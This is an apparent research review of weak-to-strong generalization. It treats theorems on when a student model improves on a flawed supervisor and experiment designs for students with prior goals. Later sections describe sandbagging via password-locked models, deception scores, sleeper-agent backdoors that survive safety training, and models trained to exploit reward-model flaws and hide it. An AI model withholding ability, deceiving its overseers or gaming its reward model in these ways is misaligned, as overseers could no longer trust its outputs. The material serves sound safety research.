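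They also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and that see a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the student improves and the labels increase. In tests on three sets of molecular data, the gain closely tracked the misfit. For one set, they compared eight students with different supervisors. The simple bound on a student's error is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest bound, 0.90, also had the lowest true error, 1.07. All eight students had errors above their bounds, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the extra terms matter in practice.

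### Other losses and the bias-variance account

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. For a convex function ψ, the divergence

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

is the gap at x between ψ and its tangent line at y. With ψ(x) = x², it equals (x − y)². Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that training cannot change.

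The proof requires a student that minimizes D(student, supervisor), but ordinary training minimizes D(supervisor, student). Because this divergence is not symmetric, the guarantee does not cover ordinary training. The proof also requires a convex set of classifiers, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju approximated by averaging the outputs of many small classifiers, for example 100.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, did without the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth. They averaged over the chance events that produce a supervisor, such as which examples it trained on. For squared error, a supervisor's average error then has two parts:

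average of (w − g)² = (average of w − g)² + variance of w.

The first part is the squared bias, which comes from the error that supervisors of this kind share. The second part is the variance, which measures how much individual supervisors differ from their average. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes and a supervisor is equally likely to predict 8 or 14. The average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The average prediction is 11, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9. A student that predicted 11 would have a squared error of only 1.

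Xu and colleagues prove that a student gains the full misfit if it predicts the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced it. If only one supervisor could have produced it, that average is the supervisor's own prediction, so the student gains nothing. In one linear model with fewer labels than input dimensions, a very large student approaches the average. But the model assumes that nearly all the variation in the supervisor's predictions is noise, so the student loses little by discarding some of that variation.

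Averaging supervisors' labels cannot remove bias. In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models, Xu and colleagues found that students did better when trained on the averaged labels of several supervisors, mostly because variance fell. But bias made up most of the loss, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. Averaging does not explain that improvement, which may come partly from the larger students' better pretraining.

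### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives another condition. A student corrects its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. This can happen when a wrongly labeled item has many correctly labeled neighbors, which are similar items such as paraphrases of the same sentence. If the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, copying the wrong label would make it wrong on many of them too.

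In one example, the supervisor is a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by ignoring every other word. A student that starts from a network's representation of whole sentences does better than the rule. It also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word, which the rule leaves unlabeled.

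Those unlabeled texts resemble the cases a developer leaves out of training because the supervisor cannot judge them. The guarantee covers such cases only if enough of their neighbors have correct labels. If a supervisor ignores one-way streets on every large map, most neighbors of a wrongly labeled map will also have wrong labels, and nothing in the data will correct the student.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes how a student could learn to judge cases that its supervisor cannot. In a simplified image task, a picture of a dog might contain an easy feature such as a face, a hard one such as a tail, or both. The supervisor can use only the easy feature, so it has to guess when a picture shows just a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor's label is usually right, and the student can learn from it that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then classify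 pictures that show only a tail, provided that a large enough share of pictures show both features.

### Capacity, regularization, early stopping and limited data

The student in the first row of the table improved on its supervisor because it lacked a feature. But large students can probably represent most of their supervisors' errors, so researchers have looked for other reasons why they don't learn those errors.

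Early stopping is one factor that affects which errors a student inherits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, with a student much wider than its supervisor. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyzed the same kind of model for every stopping time. The student starts at zero and learns each component of the labels at a different speed ψ, so after training for time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of that component.

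Suppose the truth is (10, 0) and the supervisor's labels are (10, 4), so the supervisor's squared error is 16. If the speeds are 1 for the first component and 0.1 for the second, the student's error is

100e^(−2t) + 16(1 − e^(−0.1t))².

| Training time | Student's predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 100 |
| 1 | (6.3, 0.4) | 13.7 |
| 3 | (9.5, 1.0) | 1.3 |
| 10 | (10.0, 2.5) | 6.4 |
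| 30 | (10.0, 3.8) | 14.4 |

The student does best when it has learned nearly all of the true component and about a quarter of the error. If training continues indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor, including all of the error.

Oliveira and Paquette also derive a limit on the improvement, using an approximation that closely matches their simulations. When errors are measured as shares of the target's squared size, the student's error cannot be lower than the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and a supervisor with an error of 0.9 could at best produce one with an error of 0.81. The limit exists because the supervisors in their model miss part of the target. If the target has a single component, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 supplies only 90 percent of that component, and the student cannot recover the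 rest. The limit does not apply to the example above, in which the labels contain the whole true component.

Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. One common penalty multiplies each component by ψ/(ψ + λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. With λ = 0.1, the student in the example keeps 91 percent of the true component and 50 percent of the error, for a squared error of 4.8. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) treats early stopping as a form of regularization and proves that in linear regression, a student trained for fewer steps can filter out some of its supervisor's noise.

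*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) showed that a student can improve on its supervisor without any of these advantages. The supervisor and student are linear models that use the same p features, and both train to convergence without regularization. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs. If m is at least p, the student copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the supervisor's predictions, and training selects the set with the smallest norm.

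For example, suppose the true coefficients are (10, 0), the supervisor has learned (10, 4), and the second input feature is typically a tenth the size of the first. The supervisor labels the input (1, 0.1) as 10.4. The student learns the smallest coefficients that fit this one label, which are about (10.3, 1.0). If the two features are uncorrelated, the student's average squared error is about 0.10, against 0.16 for the supervisor. A second labeled input that is not a multiple of the first would determine both coefficients, making the student a copy of the supervisor.

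The student gains here because the error is in the feature that varies less. If all features vary equally, the student loses truth and error in the same proportion and does not improve. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance of the i-th feature falls as i^(−α). In very large models with α between 1 and 2, the student does better than its supervisor whenever m is a fixed share of p below 100 percent. For α between 2 and about 2.4, m must also exceed a certain share of p.

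The analysis also covers students that are wider than their supervisors. If labels are scarcer than width, the student improves only within a limited range of label counts. If width is scarcer, the student must exceed a minimum width to improve, and more labels then help. If both are plentiful, the student copies its supervisor.

Greater capacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. In each of these explanations, the student improves because something stops it from fully learning the supervisor's errors, and several such limits may apply in the same training run. In the image task, Oh and colleagues found that with abundant data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training but lost this advantage if training continued too long. With scarce data, it could train to convergence and still do well, as long as the data was not too scarce. Zeinalpour and Najafi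 cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labels eventually removed a language model's advantage over its supervisor.

### The value of a supervisor to a particular student

Since a student inherits only some errors, a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai made this precise in November 2026. For a student that ends up with the closest predictions it can represent, and whose possible predictions form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent,

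student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where A is the error the student would have after training on the truth. Suppose one supervisor's error is (3, 0) and another's is (0, 6), so their squared errors are 9 and 36. A student that can only move along the first axis inherits all of the first supervisor's error and none of the second's. Choosing the more accurate supervisor would produce the worse student.

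Comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's labels does not show how much of the supervisor's error the student has inherited. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the answer has three components, and the student can represent only the first two. The labels are (2, 1, 1), so the student predicts (2, 1, 0). If the truth is (0.5, 0, 1), the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is (−0.5, 0, −1), the supervisor's is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. A developer without ground truth would see the same labels and predictions in both cases, and could not tell whether training had helped.

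A modest number of ground-truth labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The number needed depends on how many independent ways their students differ, not on the student's size. There is always at least one fewer of these ways than there are supervisors. These results assume squared error and a linear training rule. Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data and did not establish how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

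### Predictions for experiments

The theorems suggest several changes that an experimenter could make:

| Change | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Make the supervisor's errors easier to represent, without changing their number | The student's gain shrinks toward zero |
| Train longer on a large set of weak labels | The gain rises and then falls |
| Add weak labels, training to convergence each time | The gain eventually disappears if the errors are systematic, but not if they are random |
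| Average the labels of more supervisors | Errors that differ between supervisors shrink, and shared errors remain |

The courier's maps would suit the first test. In one set of labels, the supervisor errs on all maps with more than ten junctions. In another, it errs on the same number of maps, but only those whose street lengths add up to an even number of meters. The second pattern is just as regular but probably much harder for a network to learn, so a student trained on those labels should improve more on the supervisor.

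An experimenter could separate the effects of early stopping and limited data by training one student to convergence on few labels and another briefly on many. A gain only in the first student would suggest that limited data is the cause, while a gain only in the second would suggest early stopping. In Burns and colleagues' reward modeling results, accuracy peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data, which fits early stopping better.

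The theories disagree about how making the student larger affects the errors it inherits. A larger student may come closer to the average of many supervisors, but it can also represent more of its own supervisor's errors. Either an increase or a decrease in inherited errors would therefore be consistent with at least one of the theories.

Experimenters should also record the student's probabilities, because most of the theorems concern squared error or cross-entropy, while performance gap recovered (PGR) is usually calculated from accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.4. The student's squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the supervisor, but both answer no, so their accuracy is the same.

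### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the truth is one fixed function, but they do not require that function to be what the supervisor meant. The proof of the misfit inequality works for any function the student can represent. If the student can represent the intended reading, the literal reading and the answers favored by the pretraining prior, then the trained student is closer to each of the three than the supervisor's labels are, by at least the misfit. Measuring the misfit therefore does not reveal which of the three the student follows.

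If the student can also represent the supervisor's judgment, errors included, that judgment fits the labels perfectly and the inequality does not guarantee any gain. A November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos and corrects most of them, but a capable enough reader with enough examples would learn to predict them. The post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. This could keep a student from copying its supervisor completely, but would not itself favor the intended reading.

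When a student can represent both the intended reading and the supervisor's judgment, the result may depend on which it learns faster. In the early stopping example, the student learned the true component ten times as fast as the error. If the speeds are swapped, the student's error never falls below the supervisor's 16. The theorems take the learning speeds as given, so experimenters would have to measure both speeds in real models.

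## Students already trained toward another goal

In the experiments so far, the student had habits from pretraining but no objective that competed with its supervisor's. The usual design, described by Burns and colleagues, trains a pretrained model directly on the supervisor's labels. If that student does well on cases the supervisor cannot judge, this may be partly because it had never been trained toward another goal. Developers, however, may have rewarded their models for pleasing users or passing tests in earlier stages of training, before any supervisor asks the models to follow instructions on work nobody can check.

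A prior goal is an objective trained into a student before weak supervision begins. Weak supervision might remove that goal everywhere, or only on the kinds of cases the supervisor can label. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is an average, so it can fail to show which of these happened.

### Installing a goal, then supervising

Suppose someone trains the courier company's model to pick the quickest legal route that passes a certain brand of filling station. The company wants the quickest legal route, wherever it goes, and its supervisor can judge only maps with up to ten junctions. The experiment has four steps:

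1. Train the prior goal on maps of every size, with the filling-station route as the right answer.
2. Verify it on new maps. The student should choose the filling-station route nearly every time, on large maps as well as small ones. A copy retrained on ground truth should find the quickest route on both, because otherwise a later failure might only mean that the student had lost the ability.
3. Apply weak supervision by training the student on the company's instruction, with the supervisor's labels for small maps.
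4. Score small and large maps separately. The supervisor knows the answers on small maps. On the large maps that the retrained copy gets right, only the student knows them.

The test maps should be diagnostic items, on which the quickest route passes no such filling station.

Large maps are harder than small ones, and any extra training can damage a model, so a low score on large maps could have causes other than the prior goal. Two more students help to rule these out. One has no prior goal. The other has a harmless one, such as ending each answer with a list of the filling stations along the route, which never changes the route itself. The results might look like this:

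| Prior goal | Quickest route chosen, small maps | Quickest route chosen, large maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 80% |
| Harmless: list filling stations | 97% | 78% |
| Conflicting: pass a filling station | 96% | 45% |

The student with no prior goal does 17 points worse on large maps because those maps are harder. Having already learned a harmless goal lowers the score by another 2 points, and the conflict with the company's instruction accounts for the remaining 33. This comparison is valid only if the harmless goal is as strong as the conflicting one. Before weak supervision, students should pursue each goal on the same share of new maps, and removing either goal should take about the same number of examples that contradict it.

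The experimenter should also vary the amount of weak supervision, for example by training copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labeled maps. If the score on large maps keeps rising with more labels, the supervision is removing the prior goal there too, but more slowly. If the score on small maps reaches its ceiling while the score on large maps stays at 45 percent, the student has kept the prior goal on large maps, where nobody corrected it. It could do this without representing what its supervisor can check, since training on small maps may not change a habit on large ones.

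### Two objectives at once

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They trained students on a weak supervisor's labels for harmlessness, alongside a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. Each item contained a request and two responses, and the student had to prefer the harmless one. The team trained the supervisor on 4,000 items with ground-truth labels, had it label another 4,000 for the student, and kept 4,000 for testing. The first runs used GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and later runs added Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion.

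The conflict took two forms. In the explicit form, whenever the student already preferred the harmful response, the loss pushed it further toward that response. In the implicit form, the student also trained on 4,000 items labeled for helpfulness, and such labels can favor less safe responses. A reference student learned only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels.

To decide which items a model knew, the team trained a copy of it on ground truth. If the copy gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75, the item counted as known to that model. This divides the test into four regions, according to whether the supervisor and the student know each item. Yang and colleagues then collected the items that the reference student got right and the student with the conflict got wrong, and calculated

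deception score = newly wrong items that only the student knows / all newly wrong items.

Suppose the student knows all 1,000 items in a test and the supervisor knows 700. The reference student is right on 90 percent of both groups. With the conflict, accuracy falls to 85 percent on the items the supervisor knows and to 60 percent on those it does not. If no item changes from wrong to right, 35 of the newly wrong items are ones the supervisor knows and 90 are ones it doesn't, so the score is 90/125, or 0.72. With the same two falls in accuracy, the score changes when the supervisor knows more or fewer items:

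| Items the supervisor knows | Items only the student knows | Newly wrong, supervisor knows | Newly wrong, only student knows | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 45 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 700 | 300 | 35 | 90 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 150 | 0.86 |

A conflict that lowered accuracy by the same amount everywhere would still produce a score of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 in these three tests, so experimenters should report both drops in accuracy, here 5 and 30 points, alongside the score.

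In the reward modeling task, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the supervisor was GPT-2 Base, the smallest model. Scores were higher for more capable students and lower for more capable supervisors, with the other model held fixed. The measure itself accounts for some of this trend, because a more capable student can get more items right that its supervisor can't. But when GPT-2 XL was the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such items in the test, so that share does not explain the whole trend. Each result comes from a single training run.

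Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about did not lower the score. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model, as in the chess experiments, lowered it somewhat.

### Whether the students were deceiving anyone

Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students perceive what their supervisors know and give up accuracy elsewhere. The explicit conflict could produce the same pattern without any such perception. Let M be the probability that the student gives to the harmless response, and w the probability that the supervisor gives it. While M is below 0.5, the student's loss on a training item is

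CE(M, w) + α · CE(M, 0),

where CE is the cross-entropy and α is the strength of the conflict. This loss is lowest at M = w/(1 + α). The study set α to 0.5, which puts the minimum below 0.5 whenever w is below 0.75. If the student starts out wrong on an item, training therefore corrects it when the supervisor's probability is above 0.75 and keeps it wrong when the probability is lower. That is also the study's boundary between known and unknown items. The errors would gather where the supervisor is unsure even if the student represented nothing about its supervisor.

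The implicit conflict has no such threshold, but weak labels still leave a student less certain on these items. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, while a copy of the student trained on ground truth gave it 0.99. The reference student, trained on the weak labels, gave it only 0.53, and training on helpfulness lowered this to 0.30. An answer with a probability so close to 0.5 would change under almost any competing pressure, so a test for deception should compare items on which the reference students are equally confident.

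The students in this study also learned both objectives at the same time. The results describe how training trades one objective off against the other, but the study did not test whether weak supervision would remove a goal that a student already had.

### Students that withhold ability

Researchers have trained models to underperform and then tried to remove that goal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained student models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. With the password, experimenters can see what the student can do, so they can tell whether a poor answer reflects a lack of ability. The team then retrained the locked students without the password on programming, mathematics, explanations of faults in code, and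 multiple-choice exam questions.

A single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the exam questions took a few hundred. But these demonstrations came from GPT-4 or from answer keys, and a supervisor working beyond its competence could not provide them. A version closer to weak supervision used demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes. The retrained students did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Either the students were still withholding ability or they had learned some of Llama 7B's errors. Training an unlocked student on the same demonstrations would show how much of the gap comes from those errors.

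Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also restored most of the performance on the two coding tasks. It worked less well in mathematics when the student had learned to imitate a model with one billion parameters, because the student produced too few correct answers to reward. This method needs a supervisor that can recognize a correct answer, so it too applies only within the supervisor's competence.

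Greenblatt and colleagues also retrained students on problems from only one subject, or one level of difficulty in mathematics. This usually restored performance on the other problems too, even when each group of problems had its own password. Supervisors who can judge only easy cases may not get the same result. These students had been withholding ability on the retraining problems too, so the demonstrations directly contradicted what they had learned. If a student withheld ability only on problems beyond its supervisor's competence, the supervisor's demonstrations would not contradict what it had learned.

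Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, came closer to that case. Sandbagging means hiding ability during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify which ones. One correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on it in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations of tasks on which a model was already doing its best did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was sandbagging. If this holds more widely, training on good labels for cases the supervisor can judge may do little to improve a model's performance on cases the supervisor can't judge.

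The same experiment shows why a student with no prior goal is a necessary control. Some models that had withheld nothing also improved after one demonstration, so an improvement does not prove that a student had been underperforming. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, even when it could retrain them. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden ability may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of a goal that emerged in training.

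Restored performance also doesn't prove that the prior goal is gone. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* examined students that were told to underperform in their system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Retraining restored their performance, but mainly because it damaged their general ability to follow the system prompt. After weak supervision, an experimenter should therefore test whether the student still follows unrelated instructions.

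### Preferences that survive later training

How long a trained-in preference lasts depends on the method of later training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used US opinion survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They trained eleven copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a data mixture with a different share of Democratic answers, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Of the answers that matched either party, the share matching Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent across the copies. They then trained each copy again on each of the eleven mixtures.

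A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any copy to an even balance, using a mixture of 40 to 60 percent Democratic answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one, preserved more of the original leaning. A balanced mixture changed the copies' leaning only slightly, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. When the later training included reinforcement learning, some copies did not return to balance with any mixture.

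This grid of starting preferences and later mixtures would suit a prior-goal experiment, because it measures how much opposing supervision it takes to change a goal of each strength. Liu and colleagues ran it on questions that reworded content from the training data. In their tests on questions the training data did not cover, preferences shifted in the same direction but less. Both results cover only questions a supervisor can label and others of similar difficulty, so they don't show what happens to a preference on cases the supervisor cannot judge.

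The order of training also affected how resistant a copy's final preference was to change. One intervention on the models' weights changed 20 percent of answers from copies that leaned Republican after both training stages, and 36 percent from copies that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Republican only after the second. Two students can therefore give similar answers after weak supervision but react differently to later training.

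Other experiments study behavior that appears only after a cue. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate a well-known study in which such behavior survived standard safety training. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a certain tag, then retrained them on ordinary requests without the tag. Retraining on normal helpful responses mostly removed the behavior from one version of the larger model but not from two others. Retraining on responses in pirate style removed it from all three, although that style has nothing to do with the hostile phrase. One version of the smaller model kept the behavior through both kinds of retraining.

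When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the hostile phrase came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in retraining and returned later. An experimenter who finds no trace of a prior goal after weak supervision should therefore train the student a little further on unrelated data and test again. A copy trained only on unrelated data is also a useful control. If the prior goal fades in that copy as well, its removal can't be attributed to the supervisor's labels.

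### Goals that may be too shallow

The main objection to all these experiments is that a goal installed by a short round of fine-tuning may be shallower than one that develops during a model's ordinary training. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises this concern, noting that simple methods often detect or remove installed misbehavior. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that auditing methods that fine-tune a model may erase the deceptive behavior they are supposed to reveal, and so only appear to succeed. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), finds that the way researchers train in a hidden behavior strongly affects whether methods that examine the model's internal activity can find it.

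Greenblatt and colleagues measured the difference in a small experiment. They trained networks with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. The locked networks skipped half of the 32 functions unless given the password. Some networks learned the task first and the lock later, while others learned both from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, though still only a small number. The gap could be much larger in a model whose goal developed over months of training.

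The objection weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If weak supervision removes the filling-station goal on large maps as well as small ones, the goal may have been easy to remove. But if even a shallow goal survives on the large maps, a deeper one probably would too.

One answer is to vary the depth of the goal. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) induced underperformance in three open models in four ways, including a prompt, fine-tuning with a password and reinforcement learning, and repeated each trained version five times. An experimenter could install the filling-station goal in similar ways, and also train small models on it from the start. The number of correct labels needed to remove the goal would measure its depth. If the difference between small and large maps widens as that number grows, experiments with shallow goals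 underestimate the problem.

Redwood Research instead proposes studying habits that models already have, such as flattery or exploiting flaws in their tests. Researchers would collect examples of such a habit, train the model against them, and measure whether the habit also declines elsewhere. Adapting this to weak supervision would require a supervisor who can spot the habit only in some subjects. For example, someone who knows cooking but not tax law could penalize a model for praising bad recipes, and a tax lawyer would then check whether it still praised bad tax returns.

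Such a habit is deeply trained, as installed goals may not be, but it gives experimenters less control. They can't produce a copy of the model that never acquired the habit without repeating much of its training, and they couldn't choose how strong the habit would be. With installed goals, they can do both. If flattery about tax returns persisted as the deepest installed goals did, it would be hard to dismiss the results as a product of fine-tuning.

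## Students built to model the supervisor

Besides giving a student a goal that conflicts with its supervisor's wishes, an experimenter can train one to give the answers its supervisor would judge correct, even when the supervisor is wrong. This student serves as a positive control. The more reliably a test detects supervisor modeling in it, the more an experimenter can trust the test when it finds none in an ordinary student.

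### The value of a clean result

Suppose a test either flags a student for modeling its supervisor or clears it. Experimenters try the test on built students, which they have trained to model their supervisor, and on sound students, which they know do not. If the test clears 95 percent of the sound students and 10 percent of the built ones, a sound student is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely to be cleared as a built one. If the test clears half of the built students, this likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

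| Built students caught | Likelihood ratio of a clean result, in favor of soundness | Likelihood ratio of a flag, in favor of supervisor modeling |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95 | 20 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

Even when the test misses half of the students built to model the supervisor, a flag is fairly strong evidence of supervisor modeling, because the test rarely flags a sound student. But the lack of a flag does little to rule it out.

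The catch rate is an estimate. If a test catches 9 of 10 built students, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 56 percent, which would make the ratio about 2. If it catches 90 of 100, the true rate is plausibly between 82 and 95 percent, which would put the ratio between about 5 and 19.

A test can fail to detect a built student for mundane reasons, such as a poor choice of test maps. In the courier task, the supervisor ignores one-way streets on large maps. If few of the test maps have a one-way street on a tempting route, a student that models this supervisor will give nearly the same answers as a sound one. Trying the test on a built student would expose the problem before anyone relied on a clean result.

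### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

The simplest student built to model its supervisor copies the supervisor's answer from the prompt. When Burns and colleagues put that answer in every prompt, average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell almost to zero, so PGR passes a basic check.

The check would work less well on a student that copies only some of the time. Student A, in the earlier example, repeated 60 percent of its supervisor's errors and still had a PGR of 0.5. The confidence loss also complicates the check, because in several tasks the loss produced real gains even with the supervisor's answer in the prompt. An experimenter can confirm that a student is copying by reversing the stated answer on some test items. A student that copies will change its answer, while one that judges the item for itself will mostly keep the same answer.

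This control is suitable only for tests of behavior. The prompt contains the supervisor's verdict, so the student never has to predict it. A method that searches the student's network for an internal model of the supervisor might therefore correctly find none.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built students that had to work out the wrong answer themselves. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which made 96 students. Each student learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob.

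Bob's mistakes come from rules that a person might follow. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. He says a passage supports a proposed answer to a science question if the answer appears in the passage. In the addition questions, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Bob therefore resembles a supervisor who makes systematic errors, and the experimenter knows exactly which items he gets wrong.

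Mallen and colleagues used these students to test linear probes for the correct answer. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. Because Alice is always right, a probe could learn either to detect what is true or to predict what the student is about to say, and these two kinds of probe give different answers when Bob is wrong. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator, but in the probe.

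Most probes tracked the truth. The best kind recovered 89 percent of the gap between the student's untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and the best transferred probe scored 0.79. The transferred probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between the other two without any labels for hard questions or for Bob.

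Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the student's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. They judged this only from the kind of data the probe had trained on, so an experimenter who cannot label hard cases could apply the same rule.

Tests on the built students also showed that some methods were fragile. One method, which finds a direction in the network's activity without using labels, recovered 67 percent of the gap in one of the larger students when every prompt had the same format. When the researchers varied the wording, it recovered none of the gap, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

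Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's influence without trying to determine what was true. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, but it also scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 on three sets of questions that the students answered in much the same way for Bob as for Alice. It may therefore have been responding partly to the name in the prompt, and an ordinary student's prompts contain no such name.

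### What a probe can show about a student

A probe helps to separate ignorance from copying. If a student gives the supervisor's wrong answer on a large map, but a probe can read the right answer from the student's internal activity, the student was not simply unable to find the route. It may be modeling its supervisor, or following a habit from pretraining that happens to lead to the same answer. If the probe also gets the answer wrong, either the student doesn't represent the right answer or the probe has failed to find it. An experimenter can measure how often a probe fails in this way on built students, because their ability is known from the prompts with Alice.

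However, tests on quirky models may overstate how well probes work. Training each model to tell the truth to Alice may have made the truth easier for a probe to read. A student that has learned only from a flawed supervisor has not been trained to give true answers in the cases the supervisor gets wrong.

In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, training on weak labels alone made the correct answers easier for a probe to read. This is somewhat reassuring, but the students had also learned some of their supervisors' errors. A student may represent the truth and still answer as its supervisor would, so a successful probe does not rule out supervisor modeling.

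Burns and colleagues fit that probe using correct labels for the same kind of items as in the test. An experimenter would not have such labels for items beyond the supervisor's competence. A more realistic check would train students only on a flawed supervisor's labels, fit probes on items the supervisor can judge, and test the probes on items it can't. That would combine the easy-to-hard test from the quirky models with students that nobody had taught to be truthful.

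### A student that pleases a flawed reward model

Bob's student learned one mistake at a time, but in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a student with a more general aim: to get high scores from its reward model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the student for exploiting most of the flaws and for hiding that it did so. The student also exploited flaws that they had left out of this later training.

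These held-out flaws distinguish supervisor modeling from a collection of habits. A student that had only learned to add chocolate to recipes would have no reason to exploit a flaw that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. A student could exploit such a flaw only by using what it had read about its supervisor.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar student from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and held out five flaws. Direct preference optimization made the student exploit both the rewarded and the held-out flaws more often, and exploiting held-out flaws is what makes such a student useful. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples increased exploitation of only the rewarded flaws, and made exploitation of the held-out ones rarer than after training on the documents alone. The team suspects this happened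 because its data filtering may have left in examples where the student could have exploited a held-out flaw but didn't.

The team also tested whether the student would act on new information about its supervisor. They gave it several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference that the documents had not covered, and then asked it a question about a different article. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the tendency to favor reward models grew by 11 percentage points in the original student, which Marks and colleagues had built on a Claude Haiku model. The Llama student showed only a small increase, which could be due to chance. It may rely more on memorized flaws than on a general aim of pleasing its supervisor, which would make it a weaker control for a test that changes what a student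 believes.

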